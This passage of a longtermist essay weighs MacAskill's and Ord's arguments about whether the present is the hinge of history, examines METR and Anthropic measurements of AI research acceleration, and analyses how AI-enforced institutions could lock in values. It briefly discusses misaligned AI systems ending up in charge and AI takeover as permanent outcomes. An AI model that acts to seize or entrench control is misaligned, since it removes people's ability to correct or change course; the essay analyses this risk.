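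Ord replied that he wouldn't apply the rule to strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later, whereas extinction does prevent later hinges. He also objected that MacAskill's prior implies that extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century is almost impossible, a result that depends on assuming humanity will last a very long time.

Ord admitted that his prior also has a serious weakness. In its simplest form, it gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that humanity would have gone 2,000 centuries without such an event. MacAskill suggested that this long record without one should make people doubt any prior that makes an early event likely, and Ord agreed that this might reduce or even remove his prior's advantage.

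Neither prior is secure, so it would be unwise to rely entirely on either. Someone who gave a tenth of the weight to Ord's 5% and the rest to MacAskill's 1 in 100 million would start at about 1 in 200. They would then need a Bayes factor of about 22, instead of 11 million, to reach 1 in 10. The quiet record might justify giving Ord's prior much less weight than a tenth, but the low prior in MacAskill's argument would still come mostly from a disputed choice of starting point.

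### If only the next thousand years count

Greg Lewis, another commenter, suggested that when deciding what to do, people should compare their influence only with that of people to whom they can pass something on, rather than with that of all future people. People today can't send money to someone living a million years from now, and perhaps not even to someone two thousand years from now.

MacAskill grants that this weaker claim is much more plausible. If 100 billion people live over the next thousand years, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000, so a Bayes factor of about 11,000 would raise it to 10%, the level of belief he treats as significant. If the question is about centuries rather than individuals, a uniform prior already gives each of the next ten centuries a 10% chance of being the most influential.

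He replies that the evidence still doesn't favour this century over the next few. Humanity lives on a single planet, so one disaster could reach everyone and one person can communicate with almost everyone. That is one reason to think the present special, but it could remain true for thousands of years. Even a civilisation spread across the inner solar system would be fairly compact, since light takes less than an hour to cross the asteroid belt.

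The other reason, which MacAskill considers the best, is that the economy is growing unusually fast. If it grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10 billion billion times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth has to slow eventually. While growth is fast, people invent new technologies more quickly and are more likely to come across one that determines the future. MacAskill accepts that this makes the next few thousand years stand out from the billions that may follow, but not that it makes the present stand out from the 23rd century.

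Whether that is right depends a good deal on AI. If growth continues at about the present rate for several centuries, the argument from growth applies equally to all of them. If AI produces a century of technological progress in a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse later thought likely, most of the unusual growth could happen within a few decades, and the argument would apply mainly to those decades.

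### What someone in 1600 could not have known

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that people have become more influential over time, mainly because they know more. He argues that knowledge will keep growing, so later people will probably be more influential still.

MacAskill thinks it would have been better for a well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to do as much good as possible for the distant future to pass their money on to the present than to spend it. They would have believed that witches could summon storms and that mice formed spontaneously in piles of straw. They wouldn't have known how long humanity might last or that an asteroid could destroy it. They probably would have accepted slavery and torture, so their idea of a good future would horrify most people now. MacAskill says the same, less confidently, about someone in 1920 or 1970, since scientists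 worked out the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s. People in 2300 may see similar gaps in what we know and value today.

Carl Shulman disputed the recent part of this trend in the comments on the 2019 post. He noted that Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other founders of computer science had already discussed the dangers of advanced AI, and that people in the early 20th century feared engineered plagues. MacAskill agreed that his claim about earlier decades had been too strong and probably just wrong. Shulman thought 1960 might well have been a much better time than the present to work on these risks, because hardly anyone was doing so. Founding a field achieves far more per person than making an established field 1% larger. Growing knowledge can therefore reduce each person's influence, since more people will act on it.

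Mogensen's more basic objection is that earlier people can affect later people but not the other way round, so it is surprising that influence would rise over time. MacAskill can claim this only because he excludes from influence whatever people achieve by investing. But it's unclear what counts as investing. He counts time spent increasing the number of altruists, yet he suggests that people in 1600 may have been influential by spreading lasting values through religious institutions. It would be natural to count any spending for the sake of the distant future, but that would cover almost everything MacAskill's altruists want to do.

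The trend may also be the wrong evidence for choosing between spending and saving. Suppose spending and investing could do equal good in 1600, and both became steadily more effective at the same rate until today. Spending would have become more effective in every generation, but neither option would ever have been better than the other. To support saving, MacAskill would need to show that investing has usually done more good than spending, not just that spending has become more effective.

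Still, ignorance does limit what people can do. In MacAskill's example, if someone has a 60% chance of using a resource well and a later person has an 80% chance, the first should pass it on, even if that means giving up as much as a fifth of the value of using it well. This assumes that the later person will have the same opportunity. The person from 1600 had no AI policy to influence, so they lost nothing there by waiting. A person in 2026 who waits until 2100 may know much more about AI, but find that other people have already made the decisions.

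### Saving for a later hinge

If later people will be more influential, altruists today have a reason to save for them. An investment that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the world economy grows one percentage point more slowly than the investment, its share of world wealth still grows about sevenfold. Waiting two centuries would use up very little of a future that might last billions of years. MacAskill doesn't think people should save forever, because knowledge will eventually grow more slowly and each generation has a little less of the future left to influence.

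The fund may not survive two hundred years, though. A government may confiscate it, a war may destroy it, or its trustees may come to want something else. One commenter on the 2019 post knew of no reliable way to pass resources on to future centuries, and Shulman noted that a foundation with half the world's wealth would probably face new taxes. If the fund has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, its expected growth over 200 years is still about 2,300-fold, down from 17,000-fold. If the chance is just under 5% a year, the expected growth is zero.

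The same calculation applies if the fund survives but the opportunity disappears. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that AI will settle the long-run future within ten years is assuming a risk of nearly 7% a year, which more than cancels a 5% return. MacAskill puts the chance of extinction or lock-in into a separate discount rate, so it doesn't affect his measure of influentialness. A person could therefore accept his full argument that later people would be more influential and still have good reason to spend now, because the later opportunity may never arrive.

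### Comparing 2028 with 2040

MacAskill's low prior comes from comparing people alive today with trillions of people who may live later. On that scale, even the "few decades or a century" of the lock-in view is essentially a single point in time, so the comparison doesn't distinguish 2028 from 2040. If the question is only which of the next 20 years will be the most important for AI, a uniform prior gives each year a 5% chance, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 19 would raise one of them to 50%. That is still strong evidence, but forecasters could conceivably find it.

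The argument from knowledge is also weaker over short periods. People will understand AI better in 2040 than in 2028, but they may have fewer choices left by then. The financial gain from waiting would also be limited, since an investment earning 5% a year would grow by only about 80% over those twelve years.

MacAskill's case also does not show that the main decisions about AI come late. Even if the most important decision about AI is made in the 2030s, a later decision about something else could matter more. Candidates in the 2019 post include a final world war, the constitution of a world government, and the rules for dividing up other solar systems. Shulman doubted that the settlement of other galaxies could be the most influential time, because the population would be so large that each person would have very little influence. His objection is about influence per person, so the decisions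 made then might still matter enormously.

Decisions about AI could affect all of these later events. If a company's AI systems end up running most governments, for example, the company may have a large say in the constitution of a world government centuries later. Under the variance measure, the early decision would then get part of the credit for an outcome that seems to depend on the later one. Anyone arguing that the largest decisions about AI come late would have to show that transformative AI is far off, or that people will be able to undo its early effects. MacAskill's two arguments against the hinge of history show neither, and by 2025 he and Moorhouse were arguing that people should already be preparing for an intelligence explosion.

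## How fast AI changes compared with how fast institutions decide

People who expect one short decisive period and people who expect decades of decisions disagree mainly about speed. A parliament, a ministry or a company's board takes time to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. If AI changes little in that time, the institution can see how one decision turned out before it makes the next, so its decisions stay spread out. If AI changes a lot, several large questions come up before the institution has answered one. It then has to settle them together, or someone who can act faster, such as a chief executive, settles them instead. Old rules may also continue to apply to systems that the rule-makers never imagined.

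### Speed on tasks that a computer can check

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from the nonprofit METR, which estimates how long skilled people need for a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. In a January 2026 revision of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year at the long-run rate and about 17-fold at the recent rate.

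The recent rate is the less certain of the two. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days instead of 89. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Even at the recent rate, that range spans about eleven months of progress. By May 2026, METR was calling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

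Other critics object to what the horizon measures. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low standard. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of the tasks unrealistic because a computer can score them and mistakes rarely have consequences. But both accept that the curve has much the same shape if models have to succeed 80% of the time. So their objections are more about how capable AI is now than about how fast it is improving.

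*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, for example, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Developers train models largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and a skill like choosing a research direction is hard to check this way.

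Results from real workplaces are also less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports estimated success rates for AI agents on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data like these to argue that METR's trend and *AI 2027* greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

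He seems right about the level, since OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The evidence on speed is more mixed. The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, which roughly matches or exceeds METR's long-run rate. At METR's recent rate, it would have grown about fivefold, and these figures can't show whether it did. Naam uses a stricter standard, 80% success, and finds much slower growth between June and October.

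### How much AI speeds up AI research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people supervised the work. Outsiders had reason to be wary of such figures, since METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small.

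Anthropic then gave METR's researchers eleven weeks with its internal data and staff. The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the source of the doubling that changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The doubling applies to well-specified tasks and is measured against Anthropic's progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The main evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

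METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) wasn't the reason Anthropic's models were improving faster. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that they attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this was uncertain. People still ran the research, and METR didn't think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

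Estimates of the speed-up had been rising for weeks. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model, reported no sustained doubling of pace. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 raised the estimate to about 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

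Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster too. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check. Infobae notes METR's warning that earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog post about the assessment, reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers.

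Even so, doubling the pace of AI progress would require researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes, as *AI 2027* does, that only the software part of progress speeds up, so software must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers must get through four to nine times as much work. Good ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's employees reported a similar speed-up, about 12 times, in informal polls, though METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

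A more public test gave a much less dramatic result. In July 2026, METR's researchers asked how much someone could spend on AI agents before human researchers became better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents were better value only up to a budget of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. Further gains were hard to find because volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The agents also used older models than Anthropic's unreleased ones.

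### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out what it would take for the pace of AI progress to keep doubling rather than double just once. It describes two feedback loops. In one, better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms lead to more capable AI, which then helps find more improvements.

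They measure the strength of each loop by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. For the loop that runs through AI, they multiply the elasticities of its two steps. If a 1% gain in algorithms raises AI capabilities by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capabilities raises the rate of new improvements by 0.8%, the loop's strength is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Progress accelerates without extra staff or computers only if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

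Cunningham and colleagues make this condition easier to measure. AI would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model capability. Their rough estimate is about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. After ten points, gains of 15% would make researchers about four times as productive, while gains of 9% would make them about 2.4 times as productive, which wouldn't be enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. But progress can be very fast without sustaining itself, because companies keep adding staff and computers. The 9% may be out of date, since Cunningham's team thought it was rising and METR's assessment of Anthropic came out seven weeks later.

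Even if the loops became strong enough, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing power, 50 for each of two processes, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total to 55 units. Even if it needed no computing power at all, the total would still be 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such brief accelerations "growth spurts", which stall unless AI also starts to improve the other process.

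They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. If only the narrow ones accelerated, decisions about training and controlling AI systems could be made within a year, while decisions about schools, hospitals and employment law stayed spread over decades. Both views could then be right about different decisions.

### How long a lead lasts

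The short-period view also depends on a small lead growing into a decisive one, but recent leads in METR's time horizon estimates have been brief. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its estimated time horizon was twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which according to Lee was two months old.

A difference in pace could make leads longer. Suppose two companies start level, and each calendar year one makes as much progress as used to take 1.9 years, while the other makes as much as used to take 1.4. After one year, the slower company would need a little over four months to reach the level the faster one has already reached. After three years, it would need about thirteen months. That is a serious commercial lead, but it would probably become decisive only if the faster company also kept accelerating.

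The example may exaggerate the difference between companies. The 1.4 estimate covers all developers, including Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge leads in AI. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had not released them when METR reported. A government that compared only public models could be wrong about who was ahead and by how much.

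### Forecasts two decades apart

The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people slow progress down. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey of its panel. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) in 2047.

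Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. The institute's panel was forecasting AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could be superhuman at AI research years before it met that standard, especially if narrow capabilities accelerate first. The panel also answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which surprised even people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

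### Ten doublings for one law

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, about 1,930 days later. At METR's long-run rate, the length of task that AI can do doubles just under ten times in that period, and ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand. By Lee's figures, the actual increase was even larger over a shorter period. The model behind the original ChatGPT could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6, released little more than three years later, could do tasks of about 12 hours, which is 1,440 times as long. The Commission's first draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them later.

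The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because the last two years were part of a phase-in of the Act that legislators chose. A model that can do tasks twice as long also isn't twice as dangerous, and a parliament doesn't have twice as many questions to answer about it.

Institutions can act much faster in an emergency. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law on 25 March. AI would hardly change in six days, even if its time horizon doubled every 89 days. Parliament could move so quickly partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic, and because the Act would expire after two years. But Parliament started late. Britain had confirmed its first cases in January, and infections, which were doubling roughly every three or four days by March, had doubled many times before the bill was introduced.

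Governments could easily start late with AI too, because the measurements are noisy and companies hold most of the evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers share one measure, *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But a government that relied on perplexity alone could miss a lot of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite coming out almost three years apart, and that most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training.

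To compare the two speeds directly, take an amount of AI progress that would need ten years at Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Pace compared with 2024–25 | Time needed | What institutions could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10 years | Pass and enforce nearly two laws as slow as the EU AI Act, one after the other |
| 2 times as fast | 5 years | Complete most of one such law |
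| 10 times as fast | 1 year | Pass emergency laws, issue executive orders and make company decisions |
| 50 times as fast | 10 weeks | Much the same, but with little time to see the results |

If AI progress stays at about twice its old pace, the view that decisions are spread out or clustered is more plausible, though legislators might get only one proper attempt at a major law. A pace of ten times or more would favour the short-period view. CNA reports that METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year, but according to Infobae, METR had no confidence in this conclusion. The case for a short period would be stronger if AI's contribution to research passed the 15% threshold and models improved as quickly at judgement as at tasks a computer can check, and weaker if the recent speed-up proved temporary.

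## What makes a decision last

Rapid AI progress could force people to make many decisions within a year, but those decisions will shape the long run only if their effects last. Even a dramatic decision, such as nationalising a country's AI companies, settles very little if the government sells them the next year.

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) multiplies three quantities to get the value an event adds by bringing about some feature of the world, such as a law. The feature's *persistence* is how long it lasts. Its *contingency* is the fraction of that time for which it wouldn't have existed without the event. Its *significance* is the average value it adds per year during that part of the time.

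Suppose a bold law improves the world by 10 points a year, lasts four years, and would never have passed under anyone else. It adds 10 × 4 × 1 = 40 points. A dull technical rule improves the world by only 1 point a year but lasts 1,000 years. Even if someone else would have introduced it after 500 years, it adds 1 × 1,000 × ½ = 500 points.

### Lock-in and path-dependence

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most careful definition of lock-in. It requires both a sharp fall in the number of long-run outcomes that remain likely and notable uncertainty beforehand about how the locked-in feature would turn out. Human extinction would count. So would *global value lock-in*, an event after which powerful actors are very unlikely ever to adopt values outside a much narrower range than before.

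Other definitions of lock-in have problems. Toby Ord describes lock-in as making key aspects of the future almost impossible to change, but this doesn't specify who is unable to change them. If rulers design their successors to dislike a certain reform, the successors could carry it out but never will. The LessWrong post *What is lock in* lists another definition, under which a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. This can be too broad, since a free and comfortable society might last for thousands of years without being trapped. It can also be too narrow, because if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, which country had won could still matter enormously even if the winner's system of government changed completely over the centuries.

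MacAskill considers the Finnveden definition the best available but prefers to speak of path-dependence. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay in his series *Better Futures* (2025), he points out that nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable", so lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence. He looks for effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future. Like the variance measure, this approach treats settling the future as a matter of degree. It also includes decisions that permanently shift the odds by, for example, five percentage points without ruling out any outcome.

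### Keeping the same values in charge

People who want to control the distant future have always faced the same difficulties: they die, their children disagree with them, and the institutions they leave behind change. MacAskill describes four technologies that could remove these difficulties, and thinks advanced AI could bring all four within years or decades.

An institution that AI enforces is probably the most important way to make a decision last. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It could train an AI system to enforce the constitution and make every military and police robot obey that system. It could store copies in many places so that no single disaster would destroy them all. It could also periodically restart the original to check that later versions still agreed with it, as if the Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he had meant.

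Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify the loyalties of the other's machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a country might bind itself without anyone else's agreement. For example, it could irrevocably commit to retaliating against an attack, even if retaliating would hurt its own people.

Computers can store a record of a goal reliably by keeping several copies. Suppose a file has a 1% chance of damage in some period. With three independent copies, the chance that most of them are damaged is about 0.03%, and with five it is about 0.001%. But even if the record stays accurate, an AI system may interpret the goal differently as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest consulting freshly reset copies of the system on difficult questions, or letting copies with different experiences vote. A very cautious institution could also ban the kinds of reasoning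 that lead to such changes, including a lot of philosophy.

They think the argument about storage is solid but are less sure that people can align AI systems and keep them aligned. They claim only that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build them. They expect misaligned systems to end up in charge if people keep building more capable AI without learning to align it, and that outcome might be just as permanent.

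Immortality would let the same people stay in power. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. The evidence on how much death matters is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an unpublished analysis in which the researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. But the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

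Rulers could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems, and their makers will choose what those systems want. A dictator wouldn't need secret police if every subject sincerely approved of the regime. Democracies could also make the mistake of designing AI systems to share their current values, because moral progress may depend on new generations thinking afresh.

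A milder version of this problem could arise if AI assistants keep teaching people outdated values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses equations and simulations to study how norms might change when people use AI frequently. It highlights the risk of value lock-in when developers align AI without letting it adapt to these changes.

Finally, people might learn to edit their own beliefs and desires. A zealot could make himself incapable of doubting his religion, or a party member could prove her loyalty by making it permanent. This would matter most for the long run if these people also held power for a very long time.

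### Removing the usual causes of change

Even a ruler with fixed goals can lose power because of an invention, a natural disaster or a foreign army. MacAskill thinks three developments could make such disruption much rarer.

New technologies have often changed people's values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change disappears at *technological maturity*, when people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover. Advanced AI could also help rulers foresee disasters and avoid mistakes. But technology would probably change fastest just before maturity, so a regime would first have to survive the worst of the upheaval.

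A single world power would have no foreign rivals to force it to change its policies. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) suggests that competitive pressure has determined most of history so far, and gives Japan as an example. The Tokugawa regime largely eliminated firearms, and the samurai remained the ruling class for more than 200 years. After 1853, the threat of Western colonisation forced Japan to take up guns again and adopt many Western institutions that its elite had not wanted. A world dictator might also never have to listen to an opposing argument, and MacAskill suspects that anyone who became one would be unusually likely to be cruel.

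Several powers could also coexist indefinitely if defence were much easier than attack. On Earth that advantage has never lasted, as attackers eventually found ways around castles and trenches. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that whole star systems would be easy to defend. An attacker would have to move resources across many light years in plain view, and the defender could surround the system with dust, which would devastate anything that hit it at close to the speed of light.

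The initial division of the stars could last indefinitely. It will favour whoever is most powerful when settlement begins if the first to arrive keep what they find, or whoever is richest if governments auction the stars. Settlement might begin soon after an intelligence explosion, since MacAskill estimates that the Sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way. But he doesn't regard fixed borders alone as lock-in, because ideas can still spread across them.

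### A third of the variance this century

MacAskill used to doubt that the present is the hinge of history. He now expects about a third of the variance in the future's value to disappear this century. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, he also puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three.

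He expects most of the reduction to come from something other than human extinction or AI takeover. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. He also puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about 50%, even if no life from Earth did. Human extinction would therefore affect who lives here as well as whether anyone does. An AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation behind too. The long-run harm therefore depends on how much worse that civilisation would be, and two human-run futures could also differ greatly in value.

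The estimate attributes 33% of the variance to this century and the rest to all later centuries combined. If humanity lasts another million years, the rest averages less than 0.01% per century, so it is weaker support than it seems for the view that the largest decisions come later.

MacAskill estimates that, in expectation, people will settle a third of what matters by 2100. He offers this as his own judgement, without a calculation. The figure could describe very different worlds. People might be certain to settle a third of what matters, or there might be a one in three chance that they settle everything and otherwise they settle nothing. In the second case, a person born in 2100 would find either all the important choices still open or none of them.

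### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime doesn't need all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can be confident of staying in power for only ten years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this reaching *lock-in escape velocity*, by analogy with longevity escape velocity, the point at which life expectancy increases faster than people age.

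*AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that a regime could spread out the effort needed to stay stable, learn to build more reliable AI along the way, and decide later exactly which values to make permanent. Lock-in might therefore not happen on any particular day.

But longer terms aren't enough. Suppose every term is twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each term. The table compares this government with one whose risk starts at 10% but halves every term.

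| Terms completed | Years covered | Chance of survival if the risk stays at 10% | Chance of survival if the risk halves each term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | About 10.5 million | 12% | 81% |

With a constant risk per term, the government's annual risk falls from about 1 in 95 in the first term to about 1 in 49,000 in the tenth, but its chance of lasting still shrinks towards zero. In a footnote, MacAskill gives the general condition for a positive chance of lasting forever: the sum of all future risk must be finite, which requires the annual risk to fall faster than in inverse proportion to the time that has passed. A constant risk per term narrowly fails this condition when terms double in length, but if the risk halves each term, the chance of survival levels off near 81%.

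The risk might well fall, because each term could give the government better tools, such as loyal robot police in the first and designed successors in the second. But the second term might also bring weapons or persuasive new ideologies that nobody faced in the first.

Whether the risk falls also affects when the important decisions are made. If the risk halves each term, more than half of all the danger the government will ever face comes in its first ten years, so its opponents have their best chance early, before the government has any permanent means of control. If the risk stays at 10%, they will have comparable chances in later terms, but will have to wait longer and longer for them. MacAskill thinks people can probably already reach escape velocity. If so, they could pass a point of no return before the technology that makes the result permanent exists.

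He even thinks the American founders might have done something like this. They wrote liberal values into the Constitution, and those values have survived in a modified but recognisable form while the country has grown far more powerful. If the United States develops superintelligence first and bases AI-enforced institutions on the same ideas, decisions from the 1780s could influence the very distant future.

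Later Americans would still have to win the race and choose to build those institutions, so it would be a stretch to say that the founders had settled the matter. The Constitution also lasted partly because people could amend it, including to abolish slavery. An AI system that enforced the founders' original intentions would have preserved a much worse Constitution.

### Reasons to expect more change

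One objection is that hardly anything has lasted so far. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, criticises MacAskill's earlier claim that history tends to go from early plasticity to later rigidity. MacAskill answers the general objection by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always ends up in a slot. The comparison shows that constant change can end, but a roulette wheel is built to stop, and the dispute is about whether history is like that.

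*AGI and Lock-in* makes the better argument that society will eventually enter a stable state if it has a fixed chance of doing so each year. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the probability of lock-in is 63% within a thousand years but only about 7% by 2100. The argument therefore supports eventual lock-in much more strongly than lock-in soon. The case for an early date depends on AI greatly raising the annual chance.

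The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that immortality would keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values often change. Software can also last indefinitely, but it "consistently rots". Resetting an AI system to its original state is a reasonable way to correct gradual drift, but it works less well when the world has changed so much that someone must explain the new situation to the original system before it can answer a question, because that person could influence the answer.

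Hanson also points out that immortal beings could keep competing with one another. He thinks MacAskill's argument requires one power to take over the world, and that only an extremely fast takeoff by a single AI system is likely to produce this. He considers such a takeoff unlikely. A reader of Forethought's summary asked whether natural selection among long-lived rivals would keep changing which values prevailed.

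MacAskill answers that binding treaties or strong defences could stop the competition without anyone taking over, but this relies on technologies that don't exist yet. Hanson notes that even a ruler of the whole Earth might meet aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a good objection to the claim that a decision could last forever, but a billion years would be long enough to make it important.

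In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* provides much of the missing detail about what is technically possible, but much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

People in power might also choose to keep their options open. A dictator could step down, or spend decades reflecting before deciding anything permanent. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals even they could never change. MacAskill replies that people have often tried to entrench their beliefs by force, and that someone who has held power for a while usually has reasons to hold it a little longer, because it helps them protect whatever they value.

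MacAskill's examples support the claim about motives better than the claim about success. Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. But Mary's policy ended because she died and her successor disagreed with her, and MacAskill expects technology to remove both weaknesses.

Decision-makers can also limit how long their own choices last. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson likewise thought constitutions should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The founders of Intelsat, the international satellite network, began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones after five years.

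A law that expires after 20 years may last far too long if AI speeds up progress. At ten times the usual pace, it would stay in force through two centuries' worth of ordinary progress. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after computers have done a certain amount of computation. Either kind of limit works only if the people who made the law, or their successors, still have the power to let it lapse.

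## What the decisions made about AI so far show

Most of the decisions that could last for centuries, such as whether to let AI systems enforce a constitution, are still hypothetical. But companies and governments have been making real decisions about AI for years. Nine of the best known run from the founding of OpenAI in 2015 to an agreement at the White House in September 2026. Four questions about each one help to show how importance has been distributed so far:

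- How many people made the decision?
- Did they foresee its main effect?
- Has anyone reversed it?
- Would someone else soon have done the same?

The answers are judgements, especially the answers to the last question, because nobody can rerun 2015 without OpenAI.

### OpenAI in 2015, 2022 and 2023

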